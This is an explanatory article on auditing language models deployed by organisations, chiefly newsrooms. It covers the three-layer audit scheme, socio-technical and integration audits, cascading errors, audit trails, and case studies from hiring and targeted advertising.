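# Auditing language models used by organisations, with newsrooms as the main case

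## What is an audit of a deployed language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to an instruction. Organisations use such models to summarise documents, answer customers and write code. Few build their own. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and sells access to it. The organisation that uses the model in its own work, called the deployer, connects it to its documents, writes its standing instructions and decides which staff may use it for what. Often the deployer buys a finished tool from a software vendor that has built it on another company's model.

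An audit of a deployed model is a structured examination of this arrangement against stated criteria, with recorded evidence and a finding that someone must respond to. News organisations are a good place to study such audits, partly because so many journalists use AI. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a public-relations software company, only 21% said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*).

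### One article through a headline tool

A regional news site might use a tool that drafts headlines and summaries. A reporter files 700 words on a council meeting at which councillors voted to consult residents about closing two libraries. The publishing system sends the article to the provider's model with an instruction, written months ago by the site's product team, to produce three short headlines and a two-sentence summary with the most important fact first. The first headline the model returns is "Council to close two libraries". An editor with eleven other stories waiting finds it already filled in at the top of the page, checks the spelling and publishes. A reader who sees only the headline wrongly believes the council has decided to close the libraries, and the site publishes a correction the next morning.

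The model compressed a sentence badly, but several people contributed to the mistake. The product team told the model to be brief and did not mention the difference between a proposal and a decision. A designer chose to put the draft straight into the headline field. The editor did not reopen the article, and an executive had set how many stories each editor clears in a shift. The reporter, whose name is on the piece, never saw the headline. An auditor who follows the article from desk to desk can find out why nobody stopped the bad headline, which reading the model's output alone would not show.

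### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many models can attempt under the same conditions, so that researchers and buyers can compare their scores. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) attributes the success of benchmarks to this standardised comparison, and argues that judging a model's usefulness inside a larger system requires considering more factors, including how well it fits the workflow. For example, the regional site could not work out from a high MMLU score how often its tool reports proposals as decisions.

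An evaluation is any test of how well a model or tool performs, and the site could design its own. It might run 300 old articles through the tool and have two editors mark every headline that claims more than the article supports. If they mark nine, the error rate is 3%. That is useful to know, but nobody has yet decided whether 3% is tolerable or who has to act on it.

An audit of a deployed language model starts from a criterion, for instance that the article must support every claim in its published headline and that a named editor must approve each headline. The auditor then gathers evidence, which can include an evaluation of the tool, logs of what editors changed and interviews with staff, and reports the finding to someone with the power to fix the tool or switch it off.

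Much of this depends on whether anyone kept records. Ojewale and Suresh (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as a new model version or a test run, with the related approvals and waivers. An organisation can then reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. If bad headlines doubled in a spring when the provider updated the model and the product team rewrote the instruction, an auditor without such a ledger would struggle to tell which change caused the increase.

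Audits can also be internal, conducted by an organisation's own staff, or external, conducted by outsiders. Insiders can read the logs and question colleagues, but they tend to share those colleagues' blind spots. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Outsiders are more independent but usually see less. For example, a university researcher can collect a news site's published headlines but not the drafts that editors threw away.

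Even a newsroom's internal auditors are outsiders to the provider of a deployed LLM. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) points out that training data, optimisation objectives and update cycles are often closed to the professionals who work with the tools.

### Where the word comes from

Researchers who audit algorithms borrowed the term from social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers documented racial discrimination. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so they used their findings to persuade. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field experiments in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. Such studies match testers on everything researchers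 can control except the characteristic being studied, in this case race, so a difference in treatment points to discrimination. The audits found discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

Later researchers sent out written applications instead of human testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés that varied systematically. These studies are cheaper and easier to control, but they cover only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 hiring audits, of which only 13 looked at job offers, although substantial further discrimination happens after the invitation to interview. A test of a language model's raw output has much the same weakness, because it leaves out the editing that follows.

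The method carried over to software fairly easily. Auditors can use programs that pose as users, known as sock puppets, to send a website the same request under different identities, then compare the responses. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) found 62 algorithm audits among more than 500 papers. He defined an algorithm audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour. He excluded nine papers because they studied human behaviour instead of machine behaviour, and 13 because the system did not directly face the public. A study of how editors use an in-house headline tool could be excluded on both grounds.

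Bandy defined "audit" narrowly, but others have used the word much more broadly. It already covered tax investigations and accountants' compliance inspections, and different disciplines used it in their own ways. By 2021, Vecchione and colleagues observe, people were applying it to nearly any empirical study of an algorithm, including ordinary accuracy tests and attempts at reverse engineering. So when a vendor tells a newsroom that its tool "passed an audit", the newsroom learns little until it knows the criterion, the evidence and who had to respond.

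### Same model, different results

A "socio-technical" system is made up of people, rules and incentives as well as software. Two desks at the same news site can use the same model with the same instruction and still be different socio-technical systems. On the features desk, an editor has an afternoon for each piece, the reporter sees the headline before publication, and the tool's draft headlines appear in a side panel. On the night desk, one editor races to publish before competitors, and the tool's draft fills the headline field automatically.

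If every headline starts as a draft from the tool, the share of published headlines that are wrong is roughly the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that editors miss. As an invented example, suppose the model's error rate is 3%, as before, and features editors miss one error in ten while the night editor misses seven in ten. The features desk then publishes three wrong headlines per thousand, and the night desk publishes 21. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

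A dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product raised the same issue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public-safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the default setting, 80%, and that real users would probably do the same. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits are most meaningful under actual conditions of use rather than optimal ones. In a newsroom, those conditions can include defaults such as a pre-filled headline field.

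Testing before launch can miss problems that arise from how people use a system. Twitter said it had checked its image-cropping algorithm for bias, yet users soon found that it was centring white faces and cutting out Black ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to people using the feature in ways the team had not anticipated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing LLMs one use case at a time, asking how people use the technology, for whom and for what purpose.

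An application audit examines a single product in the setting where it is used. It is one part of a three-layer scheme that also covers the provider and the model. A socio-technical audit also measures how the people around the product behave, such as how often a night editor changes a draft before publishing it.

### Who wants what from the tool

In TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia, gives a rough account of newsroom attitudes to AI. He says executives are generally the keenest, technologists enjoy playing with the new tools, and journalists may be more sceptical. Individual journalists often love using AI for research and ideas, he says, but at the institutional level they worry about jobs and the audience's trust.

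Reporters typically want to hand off chores but keep control of the words published under their names. Editors need drafts that take less time to check than to write. This is hard to achieve because almost all the newsrooms in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* treat human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, and the extra work appears to fall to editors who were already overstretched.

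Executives want more output or lower costs without public embarrassment. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) covers a 2026 survey by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, which drew 448 responses, mostly from editorial and business leaders. It reports a warning from the survey that newsrooms were drifting towards time saved as their main measure of success. Of those who answered, 52% named cultural resistance or scepticism as a barrier to adoption. Another question found that 43% expected AI to reduce newsroom staff within three years, which gives staff who have heard that forecast a fairly good reason to be sceptical.

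Product and technical staff need a goal they can build towards and measure, and journalists' terms are hard to turn into one. For one journalist interviewed in *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (2024), accuracy included interpreting facts in a way that stays true to editorial standards. Technologists redefine such ideas in terms a machine can handle, and the finished tools often disappointed journalists even after engineers had repeatedly checked the goals with them. An audit that used "accurate" as a criterion without defining it would be open to the same confusion.

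A union representative wants a say before the organisation introduces the tool, and protection for the people it might replace. The fear of job losses has some basis. An engineer quoted in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) said that their organisation had built its own version of ChatGPT and that some proofreaders had lost their jobs as a result. In May 2025, just after Business Insider had laid off a fifth of its staff, its chief executive announced that the company would go "all-in on AI", TheWrap reported.

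### Why newsrooms are a revealing case

A faulty headline reaches the public, unlike a faulty summary inside a bank, which may never leave the bank. When the Washington Post launched AI-generated podcasts in December 2025, its own journalists said the podcasts contained errors, and one called the errors "a threat to the core of what we do". The paper kept the project and described it as normal product development. Soma told TheWrap that being right nine times out of ten is acceptable in the technology world, but that journalism depends almost entirely on its integrity.

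Journalists also treat independence as a professional value, so they tend to raise questions that staff elsewhere might let pass. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at a local European newsroom, who judged AI less by its efficiency than by whether the newsroom would keep editorial control and who would remain accountable. These concerns are about editorial authority, which the paper defines as decision rights, recognised standing to make claims of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome.

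An auditor can check some of this against a newsroom's house rules. The New York Times lets staff use AI to brainstorm search-friendly headlines but not to write articles, while Business Insider has piloted AI-generated stories, overseen by human editors, under an "AI News Desk" byline. The same headline tool could comply with the rules at both, but a tool that drafts whole stories would break the rules at the Times.

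Newsrooms are also short of money, and few can build the tools they would like. In the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey of 1,004 journalists in late 2024, 57% said their main outlet used only third-party AI tools, and 9% said it used only tools developed in-house.

### Personal, political and structural tensions

Adoption brings out roughly three kinds of conflict. One is personal tension, which arises within one person's work, such as between speed and craft, or between getting help and losing skill. One engineer in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* had tried hard to use a chatbot for debugging, as everybody advised, and found that its mistakes probably wasted more time than it saved.

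A political tension is a conflict between groups in an organisation over who decides, including whose view of contested news the tool reflects. Another engineer in the same study described an employer that was very hesitant to use the word "genocide" about Gaza and drew much criticism for it. If a drafting tool's instructions contained that preference, the tool would apply it in every summary, and most staff would never see where it came from.

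A structural tension comes from conditions outside any one newsroom, such as revenue, competition and dependence on vendors. For example, a local news site may dislike its vendor's terms but have no affordable alternative.

These labels are a working division, not an established typology. The nearest published one is in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (2025), a study with 20 journalists that separates structural and market forces, competition between organisations, and effects on individual journalists and newsrooms. Its last group combines individual dilemmas with disputes within a newsroom. Separating these helps in an audit because different people have to respond to the findings. A desk head can give the night editor more time per story, but a dispute over the word "genocide" has to go to whoever controls house style. If the provider changes the model without notice, nobody at the news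 organisation can reverse the change.

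## Which parts of the system should be audited?

A misleading headline on the regional site could result from the provider's training data, the vendor's settings, the product team's instruction or the night editor's workload, and no single auditor is likely to see all four. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before its release, and application audits examine the products that other organisations build on it.

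The scheme is a proposal based on a review of 126 documents on AI auditing and interviews with researchers, professional auditors, developers and policymakers. The paper does not report a trial of the three audits on a real provider. It rejects the simpler option of auditing only the applications. Although the harm a model does depends on where people use it, some problems, such as badly sourced training data, arise before any customer is involved, and the provider is best placed to fix them.

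### The three layers

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The provider's procedures, incentives and responsibilities | The trained model, before anyone adapts it | A product built on the model, before and after launch |
| Auditor | An outsider who understands corporate governance | An outsider who can evaluate machine-learning models | An outsider who knows the field of use |
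| Evidence | Internal documents, staff, premises, training data | Test results, the model's internal parameters, training data | Inputs and outputs, public documentation, interviews with users |
| Output | A full report to the provider's directors, with selected parts for regulators and developers | A report on what the model can and cannot do | A finding, public at least in summary, and logs of the product's effects |
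| Use in other layers | Application auditors learn which uses the provider allows | Application auditors learn which weaknesses to look for | The provider learns what to fix in the model |

In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the provider's quality procedures can catch problems specific to LLMs, documents how the provider designed, trained and tested the model, and identifies who is responsible for what. The auditor needs the highest level of access for this, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

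A model auditor has to test something that does not yet have a definite use. Mökander and colleagues suggest choosing characteristics that relate to a known social risk, carry over into products and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected input, how hard it is to extract private training data, and truthfulness. To measure truthfulness, they point to TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 fields, but warn that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. A newsroom therefore can't rely on the score to predict how well a model handles local planning law.

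An application audit has two parts. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the provider intended for the model. The auditor then assesses how the product affects people, regardless of its design, through tests before launch and monitoring afterwards.

Auditors at each layer are supposed to share their results with the other layers. If a model audit found that a model often drops words like "may" and "if" when it shortens a text, the auditor of a headline tool would check whether the vendor had allowed for that weakness. After launch, logs might show that 2% of headlines still present proposals as decisions. The provider could use those logs to retrain the model and correct its model card, a published summary of the model's uses and limits. A governance auditor would check that the provider has a procedure for receiving such logs.

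### What the authors claim and concede

The scheme rests on seven claims about auditing LLMs. Checking compliance with existing rules is not enough, because standards are immature and one model serves many purposes. Outsiders have to do the auditing, because a company under competitive pressure can ignore its own auditors. These outside auditors need the provider's active cooperation. Audits must cover both the organisation and the technology. Methods designed for single-purpose systems, such as software that reads X-rays, need substantial changes. Tests of the model itself are especially important because its developers know little about how customers will use it. Some auditing has to continue after launch.

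Mökander and colleagues accept that people may reasonably doubt the independence of an auditor who relies on the company's help, and they leave open who should do the audits. They also concede that concepts such as truthfulness are hard to measure validly, and that auditing technology cannot address some harms, such as copywriters losing work to capable models. In a newsroom, sub-editors could likewise lose their jobs to a drafting tool that had passed all three audits.

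For a newsroom, the scheme's most important gap is that it covers the provider's governance but not the deployer's. An audit would therefore not examine who may rewrite the headline tool's instruction, or who decided how many stories the night editor clears in a shift. A further layer for organisations that build on models was considered but dropped as impractical because there are so many of them. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) keeps the same three layers and also leaves out the deployer's governance.

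That is a good argument against requiring such audits of everyone, but a much weaker one against a single newsroom choosing to examine itself. The newsroom may have to do the work itself, because the 2023 scheme would require governance and model audits of providers but use application audits selectively, and a headline tool is unlikely to be a priority.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do include the deployer. In *LAAF*, they reviewed 122 studies of accountability in LLM applications and organised them into four layers: the origins of the model and its data, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. They found that writers often call for human oversight without stating which human reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. The statement "an editor checks everything" omits the same details. Their scheme synthesises other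 people's work, and they have not tested it either.

### A newsroom with a subscription

Suppose the regional site subscribes to its headline tool, which a vendor built on a provider's model. The site can answer some audit questions from its own records, but for others it depends on what the vendor or provider will disclose.

| Question | Who can answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Does the article support the published headline? | The newsroom | Compare a sample of articles and headlines |
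| How often do editors change the draft? | The newsroom | Publishing-system logs, if they keep the original draft |
| What instruction goes to the model with each article? | The newsroom if it wrote the whole instruction, otherwise the vendor | The vendor's full prompt |
| Which version of the model wrote this headline? | The vendor or provider | Logs from the day of publication |
| Did the provider train the model on the site's archive? | The provider | Training-data records |
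| What did the provider change last month, and what did it test afterwards? | The provider | Release and test records |
| Who at the provider can stop a release that fails a test? | The provider | A governance audit |

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without being able to explain it. For example, the site could run the same 300 old articles through the tool every month. If the number of misleading headlines rose from nine to 24, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The site would know that something had changed, but it would still need the vendor or provider to tell it what.

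Providers have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much model developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens to their models after release. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different set of companies.

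Even sound audit findings go out of date, because both providers and deployers keep changing the system. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers alter a model's parameters, safety layers and hidden instructions after release, while deployers change prompts and the documents they connect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLMs in hiring, concludes that a system is ready for use only in a particular configuration. A change of model, prompt, interface or permissions can alter the behaviour that was approved. If the regional site moves the draft from a side panel into the headline field, its old audit no longer covers the tool, even though the model is the same. The site should therefore record the configuration with each finding and decide in advance which changes require a new test.

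A newsroom is most likely to get answers from a vendor before it signs the contract. The Council of Europe (2024) attached a procurement checklist to its guidelines on AI in journalism. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* describes the checklist as covering the most important considerations for media organisations acquiring and introducing AI systems. Ojewale and Suresh suggest that each sector could also agree on an "audit profile", a minimum set of evidence required for every deployment. A small news site would then not have to work out its own demands and press them on a vendor alone.

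### Why AI systems are hard to audit

Buying AI by subscription makes auditing harder, but many of the obstacles apply to AI generally. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) sorts these obstacles into four groups.

The technical obstacles to auditing come from the models' complexity. An auditor can show that a model reported a proposal as a decision, but usually cannot explain why it made that error in one article and not in the next. Organisational obstacles include poor records. Developers often treat documentation as slow and optional, and companies sometimes withhold it as a trade secret.

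Adequate methods are also scarce. Verma and colleagues cite interviews with 35 auditors, which found plenty of tools for evaluating AI but not enough support for holding anyone accountable. Regulatory obstacles include laws that state abstract principles without explaining how to test for them. Some of these principles conflict, as when transparency requires a company to reveal what intellectual property law lets it keep secret. Independent auditors also have little legal protection if a company sues them over access to information.

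Proprietary LLMs are even harder to audit because their training data is closed and the provider restricts access. A newsroom can do little about either, but it can keep better records of its own without the provider's permission. If the publishing system overwrites the model's draft as soon as the editor starts typing, nobody can later find out what the model proposed or what the editor changed.

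### Faults between the parts

Even with full access, auditors who examined the provider, the model and the product separately could miss faults in how the three fit together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) use the term "system integration audits" for AI audits that deal with this problem. They screened 4,259 documents for such audits and kept 58.

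They found that such audits look at three kinds of place, or integration sites:

- **Between components of one system.** A newsroom auditor might check whether the publishing system sends the whole article to the model or cuts it off after 500 words.
- **Between a system and its surroundings.** The auditor might study how the night desk uses the drafts when several stories arrive at once.
- **Between two or more AI systems.** The auditor might examine what happens when one company's transcription model supplies the quotations for another company's summarising model.

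The audits also served four functions. Auditors used some to explore risks, for example by asking editors where a draft could mislead them. They used some to determine risks, by establishing how often a problem occurred and how serious it was. They used others to coordinate the work, by settling who would supply which logs and samples. The fourth function was procedural regularity, which means recording the steps so that somebody else can repeat them next year.

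In principle, the three-layer scheme covers all of these sites, as Davis and colleagues illustrate with the 2024 blueprint by Mökander and colleagues. Much less has been done in practice. Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Documents that dealt with general-purpose models usually separated the provider's risks from the deployer's, and the two parties rarely worked together to trace a fault from end to end.

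Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach, which the reviewers link to insiders' better access. More than half of the documents did not clearly specify the auditor's role, so the three-quarters figure must depend partly on the reviewers' interpretation. Limited access restricted even ambitious audits. In a study of the drug company AstraZeneca, external partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

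News and social media accounted for three of the review's 58 documents (5.2%), compared with 34.5% for healthcare. The documents include a study of a recommendation algorithm at a medium-sized news organisation and another of news on Twitter/X timelines. None of the titles refers to journalists drafting or editing with a language model. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review covers little work published since then, and it may have missed newsroom audits that aren't in academic databases.

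### The comparison with aerospace

Davis and colleagues take their standard from the aircraft industry, which has audited the integration of its systems since the 1960s. They describe three conditions: the auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the level where the fault could occur. They therefore have to test the whole system if the fault could arise from all of it together.

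The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why an audit should cover the people who use a system as well as its software. According to the accident analyses cited in the review, Boeing put updated control software into service without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the wider system, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Testing the software alone could not have established whether a pilot would recognise the problem and respond in time.

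The AI audits in the review mostly fell short of the first two conditions. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues count the third condition as met because they selected only documents that looked beyond the model. That seems generous, since they also found documents that reported a model's accuracy as the system's performance. One was presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma but used only measures of the model.

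A newsroom does not need a regulator like aviation's, because its mistakes are rarely fatal and it may change its prompts every week, whereas an aircraft maker cannot casually alter a certified design. It is still sensible to match each test to the fault it is meant to find, and doing so takes fairly little effort. If the criterion is that the article supports every published headline, the auditor has to sample published headlines, including those from the night desk, rather than drafts from the vendor's demonstration.

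### How an error travels

Some errors grow as they pass through several tools. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade, in which the output of one component changes what the next one does and the effects accumulate. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress.

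The same thing could happen at the regional site, as in this invented case:

1. A reporter files the story about the library consultation. The model returns an acceptable headline: "Two libraries to close if residents back council plan".
2. Phone alerts have a limit of 40 characters. The headline has 53, so the vendor's software cuts it at the last natural break and sends out "Two libraries to close".
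3. On Friday a newsletter tool summarises the week's alerts, and writes that the council has decided to close two libraries.
4. A week later another reporter files a story about library staff. The drafting tool searches the archive for background, finds the newsletter and adds a phrase about "the two libraries due to close". The editor checks the phrase against the archive, finds the same newsletter and approves it.

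A model audit would probably pass the model because its first headline was acceptable. An audit that compared the newsletter tool's summaries with their sources would find a fairly faithful summary of a misleading alert. An audit of the alerts could catch the shortened headline but not the damage it did later. Neumann and Singh make the general point that an application audit may show that something went wrong without showing how the components produced it.

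Responsibility is also divided. The vendor wrote the rule for shortening headlines, the product team set the limit, and someone else connected the newsletter to the archive. Each can see and control only part of the chain, a problem that Neumann and Singh call the stakeholder cascade. They expect AI agents to make the chain harder to trace, because an agent can choose its tools during a task and may send two similar articles through different chains.

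Testing each part separately can make a system seem more reliable than it is. If four steps each preserve a story's meaning 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain preserves it about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). Real errors are often not independent. In the library case, the misleading alert made the false newsletter likely, and the false newsletter then caused the editor's check to fail. Components can also cancel each other's errors, so the chain's actual rate may be higher or lower than the calculated 92%.

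Neumann and Singh argue from constructed examples and earlier research, and do not measure how often cascades cause harm. A newsroom could get a rough idea by taking its last 20 corrections and tracing each mistake back through the tools and people that handled the story. If most mistakes involved only a single bad draft, the newsroom would have little reason to build an elaborate system for auditing cascades.

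### The case for testing the model by itself

Neumann and Singh want cascade audits to complement model tests, not replace them. Model tests are worth keeping because they are repeatable. A tester can give two versions of a model the same articles and instruction, and attribute a consistent difference in the results to the models. But if a newsroom compares its published headlines from March and April, any difference might come from the model, a new editor or an election.

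Auditors can also run enough model tests to find rare errors. Suppose a model invents a quotation in one article out of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, an auditor needs about 3,000 articles, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A program can run that many tests overnight and check every quotation against the original text, while an editor who spent two minutes on each article would need 100 hours. The advantage shrinks when a person has to judge the output, for example to decide whether a headline is fair to both sides of a dispute.

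One test or repair can help many deployers at once. Mökander and colleagues describe a study which found that commercial systems for classifying gender were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the study was published, all the companies quickly improved their systems. If hundreds of customers had each needed to find the fault in their own product, many would probably have missed it.

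Model testing already gets most of the attention. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. A small newsroom can therefore use other people's model tests to decide which tools to try, and spend its limited time on its own instructions, publishing system and night desk, which nobody else will test.

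## How can an audit include what people do with the model?

A newsroom that audits its night desk has to measure what the editor does as well as what the tool produces. Researchers often leave people out of their tests because people are slow, vary a lot and behave differently when watched. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes that can result, called abstraction traps.

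### The abstraction traps

In computer science, abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that this fails for a goal such as fairness, because fairness is a property of the court or employer that uses the software. They wrote about programs that score defendants and job applicants, but all five traps they describe also apply to a headline tool.

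The framing trap is leaving out part of what determines the result. A developer might guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparity below some limit, provided the court uses certain thresholds. If judges follow the score only some of the time, the guarantee may not hold. Similarly, a vendor's claim that 97% of its drafts are accurate is a poor guide to the accuracy of published headlines if editors rewrite the good drafts and publish the bad ones unchanged.

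The portability trap is assuming that a tool that works in one setting will work in another. A summarising tool may do well on press releases, which put the news at the top, but badly on court reports, where one word may separate an allegation from a finding.

The formalism trap is replacing a disputed idea with a formula. A newsroom that defines balance as an equal number of quotations from each side could approve a story that meets this definition but leaves out the main evidence for one side.

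The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they see it as an intrusion. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians who were already in a struggle with each other disputed who could run the machines and interpret the results. In a newsroom, reporters might start writing opening paragraphs to suit the model.

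The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technical. If the night desk publishes bad headlines because one editor has eleven stories waiting, hiring a second editor might help more than buying a better model.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often auditors fall into these traps. They also accept that nobody can model everyone who affects a system. They advise including at least one social element alongside the technical one. For the regional site, these could be the editor and the headline tool the editor uses.

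### The socio-technical audit

Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method in *Sociotechnical Audits*. They define a socio-technical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a user audit. In an algorithm audit, the auditor varies a system's inputs and observes its outputs. In a user audit, the auditor varies what people see and observes how they respond. The paper says that others had done such audits before it defined the method. For example, researchers had found gender and racial bias in search results, then run experiments in which they showed people different results.

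Their version has four steps:

1. Recruit users who consent, and record what the system shows them and what they do.
2. Survey them to establish a baseline.
3. Change what the system shows them while they carry on using it as usual.
4. Survey them again and compare the results.

The auditors did this with a browser extension, which can alter a web page on the user's own computer, so they did not need permission from the companies they were auditing.

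They tested the method on targeted advertising, which assumes that people respond better to ads chosen for them. Of 402 people who installed the extension, 244 completed the two-week study. Participants earned $10 for setting up and $10 for each survey, one at the end of each week. During the first week the extension recorded every ad it could detect, and whether the participant saw or clicked it. The researchers had paired participants at random, and in the second week each person saw only ads originally aimed at their partner. In both surveys, participants rated from 1 to 7 how interested they were in the ads and how well the ads represented them. They also tried to recognise ads they had seen.

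People were lukewarm about their own ads and liked their partner's much less. Average interest was 3.89 in the first week, just below neutral, and fell to 2.74 after the swap. Their sense that the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. But participants seemed to get used to their partner's ads. Interest in those ads rose by 16.9% between the two surveys, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent benefit of targeting could come from repetition, a possibility auditors could not have identified by studying the ad system alone.

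The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence that people got used to the new ads. Everyone had their ads swapped, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed without the swap. The steady ratings for people's own ads make a general drift less likely, but the first survey had already shown participants some of their partner's ads. In the main statistical model, the change of week had a significant effect only on recognition, so the finding about interest depends on follow-up comparisons.

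The study also could not show how targeting affects sales, because participants clicked only 123 ads in total. The extension did not cover phones, where people presumably kept seeing their usual ads, and two weeks is too short to show whether the effect would last.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

Later auditors have applied the broader idea inside organisations, though not always with an intervention. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

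In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026), who works for the audit firm Eticas, examined all seven stages of this process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired one candidate with one vacancy. The paper does not describe TalentClue as an LLM, but the arrangement resembles a newsroom's because a purchased tool offers candidates and a member of staff chooses among them without written criteria.

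Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dividing the shortlisting results by salary and hours gave a different picture:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
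| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

United States guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although European law has no such threshold.

Galdón-Clavell is a little unfair to audits of the model's output when she argues that one would have stopped at the reassuring overall figure, since anyone with the same output could have broken it down by salary. The advantage of examining separate stages is clearer in real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. A test of TalentClue's search would have missed this drop, because it happened after the search.

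The audit could not establish why it happened. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts. The agency had no record of which search terms analysts used or why they rejected people. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody had recorded whether they did. The vendor did not disclose how it matched or ranked profiles. The agency also did not systematically collect employers' decisions, which makes the overall hiring figure less certain.

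The results also changed over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to fix it. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, so it is unclear whether the process became fairer or just more competitive. If an auditor had looked at only one of those years, the size of the problem they reported would have depended on which year they chose.

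### Hiring with a language model

*Can AI Judge You?* covers a narrower part of the process, but with more control. The researchers wrote 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing particular qualifications, and had four LLMs assess each one 20 times. They also varied the question, asking the models to accept or reject a candidate, give a mark from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, fill in a checklist of qualifications, choose between two candidates, or rank four.

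The models' judgments depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet that model still shortlisted the candidate every time it was asked for a yes-or-no answer. When comparing two résumés, all four models favoured whichever came second, and two of them chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. A newsroom that asks a model to choose between two headlines should therefore try both orders.

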